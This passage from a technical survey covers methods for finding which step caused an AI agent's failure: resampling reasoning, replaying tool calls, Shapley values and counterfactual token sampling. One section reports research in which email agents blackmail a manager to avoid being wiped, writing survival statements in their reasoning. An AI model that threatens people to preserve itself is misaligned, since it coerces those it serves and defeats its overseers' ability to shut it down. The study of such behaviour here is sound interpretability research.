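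Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures taken from inside the model. The first is how much attention a sentence gets from what they call receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences when resampled, with a rank correlation of 0.22. For the second measure, they blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed, with the text held fixed. This measure's correlation with resampling was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

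These correlations are positive but weak. We should expect some disagreement because resampling is noisy and includes effects that pass through new sentences in between, while blocking attention measures only the direct effect on text already written. Still, ranking sentences by attention would often give an investigator a different list from ranking them by resampling.

The noise matters when a response has many sentences. If the true success rate is 50% throughout, two groups of 100 continuations will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20. Across 144 sentences, that would make about seven look important by chance. Du and colleagues, who drew 50 continuations per step, account for this by looking for lasting shifts in the success rate along the whole response. They call a step consequential only if it is at least 95% likely to have moved the rate by more than 10 points.

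Such steps were fairly rare. In correct responses, they often included steps that managed uncertainty, as in *Thought Anchors*, but for a small Qwen model in its thinking mode, they also often included calculations. The models differ, and Du and colleagues split the text at paragraph breaks instead of sentences, so it isn't clear how far the ranking of step types generalizes.

Reading the reasoning is not a reliable substitute for resampling. Du and colleagues describe two similar steps in one geometry solution, in which the model suggests that it may have made an error. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the consequential steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but well below the best performance possible given the noise in the data.

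*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness under a different definition, in which a step is important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. On a balanced set of steps, where guessing gives 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% accuracy from the text, while small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activations reached at least 80%. The labels came from a gradient method, which may favor the classifiers, although Nikankin and colleagues also ran a control with other labels.

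### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence often doesn't remove the idea. Suppose the refund agent reads the outdated policy, writes "This order qualifies" and then pays. With that sentence in place, the refund rate is 0.9. When the model resamples the sentence, half the new versions mean the same thing. The other half mean something different, and the refund rate after them is 0.7, which gives an importance, measured as divergence, of 0.15. But in 60% of the runs with a different meaning, the agent still concludes a few sentences later that the order qualifies. In the remaining 40%, the idea doesn't reappear and the refund rate is 0.4, which gives a divergence of 0.75.

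Macar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Thought Branches* while studying a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. A model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional consulting firm. Emails in the inbox show that a manager named Kyle plans to wipe the system at 5 p.m., that only he can stop the wipe, and that he is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair. The researchers collected 20 blackmailing runs from each of four open reasoning models in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labeled each sentence by its function.

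The reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. Macar and colleagues couldn't tell from plain counterfactual importance whether these statements were the motive, because it was roughly the same for every type of sentence, so they introduced two further measures.

Resilience is the number of rounds of removal and resampling that an idea survives. After each resample, a program searches the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, the program cuts the text there and resamples again.

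The other measure, importance++, keeps only the runs in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\; T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr].$$

Self-preservation sentences scored lowest on resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four interventions. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Two groups of 100 runs with the same true rate would show an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, so these scores are not evidence of an effect. Sentences that made plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had higher importance++. The labeling rules also put plans that emphasized survival in the self-preservation category, which, if anything, should have raised that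 category's score.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements look more like rationalizations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models act to preserve themselves. The prompt for every continuation included the emails announcing the wipe, so a model could have responded to the threat without writing about survival. Testing that would require changing the emails.

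### Sentences the model would have written

Investigators can also add a sentence to the model's reasoning. Earlier researchers often wrote the sentence themselves, for example to see whether a model drops a plan after an expression of doubt. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and pick one that expresses the intended meaning.

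Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and in a related one about whistleblowing, in which the model reports someone's misconduct. The inserted sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences or alternatives, or called for a pause. Off-policy sentences came from the researchers, from a different model or from the same model in another context. These sentences had effects on the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing that clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions.

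They also checked how the text right after the insertion responded, and repeated this check on math problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no local effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no local effect | Math: no local effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
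| Different model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. Most of that gap comes from cases where the model acknowledged the resampled sentence and then carried on as before, and it changed its plan almost equally often after either kind. In math, by contrast, the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. The evidence for on-policy edits therefore comes mainly from the final outcomes in the two decision scenarios, and it may not extend to every kind of task.

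In a 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues attributed the weak effect of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model treats the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". The evidence for "not me" is thin. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning, but the models detected edits only slightly better than chance, and did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's. When told that an edit had been made and asked to find it, the models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time but almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step, which fits "not relevant" better.

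Some newer models are more sensitive to replaced text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell their original turns in a conversation from replaced ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Models almost never mentioned the replacement unless asked. A model may also respond differently to foreign text without being able to report it, so none of these results fully rules out the possibility that a model reacts to text because it didn't write it.

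Whether to use an on-policy edit also depends on what the investigator wants to learn. To find out whether the refund agent's own doubts would have stopped the payment, an investigator should resample its next sentence until one questions whether the policy is current. If none does in several hundred samples, there is no on-policy sentence to test, but the investigator has learned that such doubts are rare at that point. A developer may instead want to know whether a warning inserted by a monitoring program would stop the agent. A handwritten sentence is the right test for this, because in real use the warning would also be text the agent didn't generate.

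### Where the comparison can mislead

All of these measures except the advantage depend on a rule for deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues turn each sentence into a vector with a small language model and count two as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and redrawn sentences in their data, and Macar and colleagues also use a median. About half of redrawn sentences therefore count as different, whatever they contain. If a model mostly paraphrases itself, many paraphrases will count as different and pull the importance toward zero. The rule can also discard the most informative runs by treating opposite sentences as the same, because "The policy covers this order" and "The policy does not cover this order" share nearly all their words and may get similar vectors. An investigator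 can at least try several thresholds without drawing new continuations.

Importance++ has a more serious problem, because it selects runs by what the agent wrote *after* the change. In the refund example, the rate was 0.4 when the idea that the order qualifies never returned. Suppose those are the runs in which the agent noticed the policy's old date, and that noticing it kept the idea from returning and also made a refund less likely. The idea might then have no effect on refunds. If the investigator could block the idea in every run that had a new sentence, the refund rate would stay at 0.7, so importance++ would greatly overstate the idea's effect. The plain measure doesn't have this bias because it selects only on the redrawn sentence. The finding about self-preservation also has separate support, since Macar and colleagues inserted survival statements directly and saw almost no change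 in the blackmail rate.

Resampling also can't show what a sentence did when the outcome never varies. If the agent pays every refund under $10, all continuations for such an order end the same way and every sentence has an importance of zero. The same happens when two reasons are each enough for the decision, as with duplicate copies of the outdated policy. This limits which runs researchers can study with resampling. Du and colleagues found that their smallest model was already likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. In such cases the cause is mostly in the prompt or the model's training, and an investigator has to change the input to find it.

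In one experiment, Macar and colleagues sampled many reasoning traces, although *Global CoT Analysis* describes both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* as studying a single trace and its resamples. They had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, using eight prompts on which its answers varied. For each prompt, they generated 500 runs, drew one continuation from each sentence and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. In one case, a reminder that the question was only whether to *interview* the candidate raised the rate of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

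Even a sentence with a large effect may not explain the decision. Macar and colleagues also studied runs in which a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When they transplanted that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, it still made the model more likely to give the hinted answer. Similarly, in the refund case, resampling might show that "This order qualifies" raised the refund rate, but the agent may have written that sentence partly because the customer sounded desperate, which its reasoning never mentions.

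## How is a run replayed across tool calls, code and searches?

To replay a run, an investigator restores the model and its environment to their state at some step and runs the agent forward from there. Resampling a sentence of reasoning requires only the text that came before it. Resampling a search query is harder, because the investigator has to run the new query against the index the agent searched the first time. If the agent has also edited files or written to a database, the investigator has to undo those changes before letting it continue.

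### What has to be restored

The message history is the easiest part to replay, because the investigator can feed the recorded text back to the model. If the program around the model had shortened the history, the investigator needs the shortened version. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added replay to a group of agents that solve math problems together. After each turn, they saved the conversation, including tool outputs; each agent's role, prompt and tools; and the model's name and sampling settings. That was enough because these agents change nothing outside the conversation. Adding replay took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time. They could not replay failure logs published by other researchers, because those logs contained only messages.

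A coding agent also has files and running programs, which must be restored to the same point. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while a program restored alone works on files that have changed since. One older method copied the files and then repeated every earlier action, which took 14.2 seconds per restore. A typical step changes only about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of its file data, so DeltaBox stores only the changes and restores a state in about 2 milliseconds. In tests where a coding agent kept returning to earlier states, saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the total time, compared with 39 to 51% for older systems.

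It is easy to forget that a tool's output can depend on the clock or on outside services. If a company allows refunds within 30 days and the investigator replays the run a week later, the same order may no longer qualify. According to *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a tool can be replayed from its recorded inputs and outputs only if the output depends on the recorded input alone, which rules out tools that read the time or a database.

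The model itself may not repeat its output either, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Shah attributes this to rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. Replay was exact for a model that ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed.

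Rounding differences have little effect on attribution. The investigator keeps the recorded text up to the branch and samples only what follows, so these differences add only slightly to the existing randomness. It is a more serious problem if the provider has replaced the model since the incident, because the new samples then come from a different agent. Chawla and Koul save the model version with every call so that investigators can detect the change.

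### Where the later tool results come from

Once the agent takes a new path, it makes new tool calls, and the investigator has to supply the results. These can come from live tools, a restored snapshot, the recording or a model that imitates the tool, and the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose the company deleted the outdated refund policy after the incident, and the investigator now redraws the agent's search query. The recorded run ended in a refund, so its refund rate is 1, and the query's apparent effect is the drop from 1 to the refund rate in the replayed runs.

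| Source of the search result | Refund rate after redrawing the query | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live search of today's index | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Snapshot of the original index | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Recorded result, whatever the new query | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model that always writes a current policy | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Only the snapshot gives the right answer, because with live tools, differences between runs can come from either the agent or changes in the tools' responses, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*. One way to check for such a change is to send the *recorded* query to the live search. If the search no longer returns the outdated policy, the index has changed.

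Replaying a run with live calls can also refund the customer a second time. Snapshots don't prevent this because they cover only what is inside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a write to a remote database requires help from the service, such as a transaction it can cancel, output it holds back until later, or a second action that compensates for the first. Reversing a payment recovers the money but doesn't unsend the email that told the customer about it. For the refund agent, a simpler solution is to treat its request for a refund as the outcome and never send the request. If the agent did anything after paying, the investigator would need a test copy of the payment service to supply a reply.

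Replaying recorded results is safe, costs almost nothing, and works well when the agent's calls don't change. Chawla and Koul use recorded results to test repairs to an agent's code. In one of their six incidents, an agent issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. Their test replays the model's recorded request, runs it through a new version of the refund tool with a spending cap, and checks that the cap blocks the payment. In all six incidents, the test failed with the old tool and passed with the repaired one. A test that also replayed the tool's recorded output failed with both versions, because the new code never ran.

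Replay can return the wrong result when the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run. Chawla and Koul's software matches recorded results to calls by tool name and call order, and stops if the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than before. If the agent only rewords a search, the number of calls stays the same, so the software would return the outdated policy as though the new query had found it. This is why the query's effect shrinks to 0.20 in the table. Khatchadourian recommends an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the recording.

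### Same tools, different arguments

A replayed agent often makes tool calls that don't match the recorded ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between two runs' sequences of tools averaged 0.87, while the overlap in their arguments averaged 0.69. Part of this gap comes from how the scores are defined, because the argument score also drops when two runs call different tools at the same step. When runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. A replay system that requires identical arguments will therefore often find no recorded result, while one that matches only tool names will often return the result of a call with different arguments.

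In Yagubyan's tasks, variation in the arguments had no significant relation to whether the agent succeeded. Agents were correct 90% of the time on tasks where their sequence of tools was stable, but only 61% of the time where it varied. Whether an argument's wording matters depends on the tool. A contact lookup may treat "Alice" and "alice" alike, but in the refund case the wording of the query determines which policy the agent reads.

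Khatchadourian used a stricter measure, counting only cases where all runs matched. On tasks about faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. One extra lookup makes a sequence count as different under this measure, but would only slightly lower Yagubyan's score. Scoring only the final decision would miss some differences between runs. In one case about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one also called the tool that alerts a human.

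### Letting a model imitate the tool

A language model can imitate a tool and answer any call the agent makes, including calls nobody recorded. It does this much better for tools that read data than for tools that change it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code, and asked for the tool's reply and the new state. The models got the state right 97 to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. All seven ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have lowered their scores. However, an investigator usually doesn't have an outside service's source code, which would make the task harder.

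These errors are hard to see in a replay because the reply can be perfect while the state is wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50 to 64% of failures on calls that should have changed at least three things. The agent would carry on normally until a later step read the wrong data.

A model that imitates a search has no access to the company's index. Asked for a refund policy, it would probably write a sensible one, and the replay would then lose the outdated document that led to the refund. Simulated error messages can also lose detail. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that a baseline simulator returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes. Simulated tools written as code reproduced those codes much better.

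Simulated tool results are still useful for rough screening. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognized 96.7% of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases. The drop of about five percentage points is tolerable for sorting runs, but it could hide the effect of a single step.

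### Redrawing one step

Once the tools give trustworthy results, an investigator can change a step and count what happens. Shah's five kinds of intervention, which the software Causal Agent Replay carries out, give these rates in the recorded refund run, with a snapshot of the original index:

| Intervention | Example in the refund run | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent writes a new query | 0.52 |
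| Force an action | The agent must send a query that fetches the current policy | 0.10 |
| Replace a tool result | The current policy replaces the outdated one | 0.10 |
| Edit the context | The pressing sentence disappears just before the decision | 0.50 |
| Change the model | Another model takes over at the decision | Depends on that model |

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test program built around the third kind. The program sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies to test how the agent handles faults.

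Shah's method for finding the responsible step uses the first kind. It keeps everything before a step as recorded, redraws the step from the same model, and runs the agent forward many times. Redrawing the query lowers the refund rate from 1 to 0.52, and redrawing the decision lowers it to 0.80, so the query seems to matter most. Rerunning the refund tool leaves the rate at 1 because the tool carries out the agent's call.

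But redrawing the query also redraws the decision, because the agent decides again after reading the new search results, so the drop of 0.48 includes the effects of both. Suppose the agent had begun with a greeting that influenced nothing. Redrawing the greeting would also redraw the query and the decision, and the refund rate would again fall to 0.52. The size of the drop alone therefore can't distinguish an early step that had no influence from an important one.

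Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the *latest* step where redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. This is the last step where deciding again could have saved the run. In the refund case, it is the decision. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step system in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule picked that step.

The result depends partly on how many runs the investigator does. With ten redraws of the decision, there is an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) that all ten end in a refund, in which case the investigator would name the query under this rule. If the agent refunded 99% of the time after reading the outdated policy, an investigator with a hundred redraws would probably name the query, while one with many thousands would name the decision. The rule also doesn't measure how much the chosen step mattered compared with earlier ones.

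The advantages from resampling help with that, because each one is the change in the refund rate across one step. The advantage is 0.28 for the query and 0.20 for the decision. It is zero for the greeting, because the rate is 0.52 before and after it.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

When a failure requires two mistakes, testing steps one at a time can't divide the responsibility between them. Shah's second artificial system fails only if two independent steps both go wrong. Its figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. In a run where both went wrong, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.30. These drops of 0.91 and 0.70 add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91.

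The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides such a total. Let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. Starting with no steps fixed, we fix them one at a time in some order and record how much each one raises the failure rate. The Shapley value of step $i$ is its average contribution over all orders,

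$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $S$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in the order. In Shah's system, a mistaken step that we fix first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30, a gain of 0.21. If we fix it second, it raises the rate from 0.30 to 1, a gain of 0.70. The average is 0.455 for each of the two steps, and zero for a third step that has no influence.

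With many steps there are too many orders to try, so Shah samples some at random, pairing each with its reverse to reduce noise. The software reruns the agent every time it needs $v(S)$, even for a set it has already measured, because reusing an estimate would hide part of the noise and make the confidence intervals too narrow. The estimates for the artificial system were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. This is good evidence that the estimator computes what it should, but weaker evidence about real agents, whose steps are rarely independent.

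In the refund run, the steps depend on each other, so each one's contribution varies with the order in which we fix them. The refund rate is 0.52 with neither step fixed, 0.80 with only the query fixed, and 1 with the decision fixed, whether or not the query is fixed too. If we fix the query first, it contributes 0.28 and the decision contributes 0.20. If we fix the decision first, it contributes 0.48 and the query contributes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the query contributes 0.14 and the decision 0.34.

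| Step | Drop when redrawn | Successive difference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Decision | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Refund tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The successive differences rank the query first and the Shapley values rank the decision first, although both add up to 0.48. Successive differences show how each step changed the chance of a refund, in the order the steps happened. The rankings differ because Shapley values also count the reverse order, in which the decision to refund is already fixed when the agent writes its query. Measuring that case requires forcing the agent to choose "refund" even when it has just read the current policy, after which it would do so only 10% of the time. An investigator who wants to know how the run went wrong should probably prefer the successive differences.

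The commitment rule has a more practical use, which is to find the latest point at which a second look could still have stopped the payment. Here that point is the decision, which suggests putting a human check there. A developer deciding whether to delete the outdated policy doesn't need these scores, because replacing the search result already shows that the refund rate would fall to 0.10.

### Removing a tool from the agent

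Shapley values can also divide credit among an agent's tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs the agent from the start with different subsets of its tools and measures how similar each answer is to the answer it gives with all of them. With 8 tools there are 256 subsets. The method always tests the subsets that leave out a single tool, then samples about half of the rest, which takes about 130 runs in total.

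Horovicz tested the method on easy cases, questions that clearly called for one tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic. Removing the highest-ranked tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-ranked one lowered it by 0.05. With four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool still ranked first on six of seven questions. Similarity is a poor outcome score for many incidents because opposite answers can look alike, but an investigator can use the same procedure with the refund itself as the outcome.

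Even then, a tool's importance differs from a step's importance. Suppose the refund agent pays 52% of the time with both tools, 30% of the time without the search tool, and never without the refund tool. The Shapley values are then 0.41 for the refund tool and 0.11 for the search tool. The refund tool gets most of the credit because the agent can't issue a refund without it, even though rerunning the refund step had no effect. The scores describe what the tools allow the agent to do, but they don't show which of its choices went wrong.

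### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

Redrawing a step shows no effect when the agent makes the same mistake every time, so several methods replace the step with a better one and see whether the run succeeds.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model write three small corrections for each step of a failed run. If any of the three turns the failure into a success, they call the step causally responsible. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures on four benchmarks. (The total is approximate, because the passes and failures listed for the programming benchmark add up to more than its number of problems.)

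Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected version only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, which cover arithmetic, web search and medical browsing and account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted the new outcome. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with about 91% of the repairs they could assess on web search and 86% on medical browsing. On arithmetic, the step-by-step format that the method requires lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

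A bigger problem is that a successful correction doesn't prove the original step caused the failure, because the correction can add something the agent never had. In *CausalFlow*, the model that writes the corrections is given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on web search, though it rose slightly on programming. In the refund run, an investigator could "repair" even the harmless greeting by adding "I can't offer refunds on this order", which would prevent the refund even though the original greeting didn't cause it.

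Luck can also make a harmless step look responsible. Suppose three corrections to the greeting have no effect, and the agent is rerun from that point after each one. Each run still has a 48% chance of avoiding the refund, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.52^3$, or 86%. A rule that accepts one success in three would usually identify the greeting as the cause. Bonagiri and colleagues also report a precision of 0.68 to 0.84 for the steps they flag, but they count a flagged step as correct if some correction rescued the run. That is the same test that flagged the step, so the precision can't show that the step was the cause.

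In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct the steps of a failed run in order and label the earliest one whose correction leads to success as the decisive error. They also insert errors into successful runs, so they know which step they broke. They used more than 2,000 labeled runs to train a small model that finds the decisive step from the log, without replaying the run. Their rule tends to pick earlier steps than Shah's. In the refund run, Shah's rule names the decision, while theirs would name the query, or the greeting if a clever enough correction there led to success.

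Ma and colleagues make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Their system, DoVer, reads the log of a failed run, guesses which step went wrong, edits a plan or an instruction there, and reruns the agents three times from a saved state. The guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. After an edit, 18 to 28% of attempts succeeded on web and general-assistant tasks, and 49% succeeded on math problems. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failure, so they measure whether a repair works and don't insist that a single step was at fault. Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that.

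Comparing a correction with plain redraws of the same step separates the correction's effect from chance. Redrawing the refund agent's query gives a refund rate of 0.52, and correcting it so that the search returns the current policy gives 0.10. The correction therefore prevents 42 more refunds per hundred runs than a redraw does. If correcting the greeting had no effect, the refund rate would be 0.52 whether the greeting was corrected or redrawn.

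## Would this particular run have gone differently?

If the search returned the current policy, the agent would refund this customer in 10% of new runs, each with fresh random draws. A counterfactual for the recorded run keeps that run's draws and changes only the policy. We know those draws led to a refund when the agent read the outdated policy, which raises the refund probability to 12.5% under the usual model of the sampler.

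### Keeping the luck and changing the cause

Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three stages. The investigator infers the noise from what happened, changes the cause, and then predicts the outcome by running the equations forward with the inferred noise.

In the refund agent's structural model, the recorded refund means that the draw $U_R$ fell below the threshold of 0.8. Under the current policy the threshold is 0.1, which gives

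$$P(U_R < 0.1 \mid U_R < 0.8) = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.125.$$

This agrees with the average over fresh runs. Under the outdated policy, 80% of runs end in a refund, and 12.5% of those would also have ended in one under the current policy. The other 20% had draws above 0.8 and would not have ended in a refund under either policy, so the overall refund rate under the current policy is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

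The same method applies to the pressing sentence. The query fetched the outdated policy, which had a probability of 0.6 with the sentence and 0.2 without it, so without the sentence it would still have fetched that policy with probability 0.2/0.6, or one third. The agent would then have given a refund with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the query had fetched the outdated policy, and 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 if it had not. The chance of a refund in this run without the sentence is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.14 in fresh runs without it. According to this model, there is a 75% chance that this customer would not have received a refund without the sentence.

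### Recovering the noise behind each token

A real agent chooses among thousands of tokens, so a single threshold isn't enough. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat Gumbel-max sampling as the causal model. With $G_i$ as the noise for token $i$, the sampled token is

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + G_i).$$

An investigator who has the noise values can change the context, recompute the probabilities and pick tokens again with the same noise. Because the noise is known, the counterfactual text is fully determined. Storing one value per vocabulary token at every position would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state and regenerate the values as needed.

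Most logs don't contain the generator's state. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text using hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each recorded token, the procedure draws a total (logit plus noise) from a Gumbel distribution whose location depends on all the logits. It then draws a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution cut off at the recorded token's total, so that the recorded token still wins. Subtracting each token's logit from its total gives its noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts. If a counterfactual runs longer than the original, the extra tokens get fresh noise.

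Gumbel-max sampling is counterfactually stable, meaning that it switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the probabilities of tokens A and B change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. If the sampler originally picked A, it picks A again, because A has become relatively more likely. If it picked B, it keeps B with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With only two options, Gumbel-max sampling always gives the same results as the threshold model, so the 0.125 for the refund still holds. Sampling only from the most likely tokens, as some software does, can break the stability guarantee, although shared noise still kept the texts closer together in tests by Chatzi and colleagues.

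The inference even works on text that no model wrote. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovers noise that would have made a language model produce a student's essay, then replays it with a prompt that asks for a better essay. The noise is multiplied by an adjustable factor $\beta$, with higher values keeping the revision closer to the original. This scaling is useful for teaching but unsuitable for attribution, because any factor other than 1 changes the model's token probabilities. The similarity between the two texts then partly reflects the investigator's choice of $\beta$.

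### Changing the model instead of the message

Ravfogel and colleagues also apply the method to changes inside the model. They infer the noise under the original model and replay it through an altered one to see what a particular sentence would have been if the altered model had written it. A developer could use this to ask whether a retrained refund agent would have paid this customer.

One of their alterations edits GPT2-XL's weights so that the model places the Louvre in Rome. Of 75 sentences that had mentioned Paris, 54.6% mentioned Rome in the counterfactual version and the rest still mentioned Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. On unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed the text by 10 to 15%, measured by edit distance, and the other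 alterations they tested changed it more. Since both versions used the same noise, different random draws cannot explain these side effects.

### The same data, different answers

No number of runs can confirm the 0.125, because other noise models produce exactly the same refund rates. The draws that decide the outcome under the two policies might be unrelated, or they might be opposed, so that luck favoring a refund under one policy works against it under the other. The table applies three noise models to the recorded run, first replacing the policy and then removing the pressing sentence just before the decision.

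| Relation between the two draws | Refund with the current policy | Refund without the sentence at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same draw, as with Gumbel-max | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Unrelated draws | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Opposed draws | 0 | 0.375 |

The first and last rows are also the limits of what any noise model allows. For the policy, the range is narrow enough to conclude that this refund would almost certainly not have happened. For the sentence at the decision, the chance that it made the difference is anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. A court deciding whether it more likely than not made the difference could therefore reach different verdicts under different noise models, even though they all fit the data perfectly.

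Removing the sentence from the start gives a firmer answer. If the query and the decision have separate noise, the chance of a refund is then between 0 and 0.25 under every noise model, so the probability that the sentence made the difference is at least 75%.

The best argument for Gumbel-max is that the alternatives can behave oddly. A common sampling method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the options in proportion to their probabilities, then picks the option where a random number lands. Suppose the options are "escalate", "refund" and "ask", in that order, and their probabilities change from 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.22, 0.78 and 0. A run that drew 0.21 switches from "refund" to "escalate", although "refund" gained more. If "refund" comes first, no refund ever switches, so the counterfactual depends on the order of the options. Ravfogel and colleagues also cite a theorem about samplers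 that give each option a fixed score, add independent noise from the same distribution, and pick the largest total. Under the theorem, only Gumbel noise makes such a sampler reproduce the softmax for three or more options. But a sampler need not work that way, and other stable samplers exist.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the approach more broadly. In this view, a language model is a set of probabilities, and the sampler's code is an implementation detail that could change without changing the model. The recorded run therefore gives no information about what would have followed a different prompt, and the right procedure is to run the model on that prompt. For the refund agent, this gives 0.10 for the policy and 0.14 for the sentence. Beckers regards stability as a bias toward outputs close to the original, which is unhelpful when looking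 for a small change that would have altered the outcome.

The choice of view depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the software used Gumbel-max sampling and the log contains the generator's state, there is a definite answer about what that program would have done. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library, works this way. Without such a log, reporting the whole range is more honest than reporting 0.625 alone.

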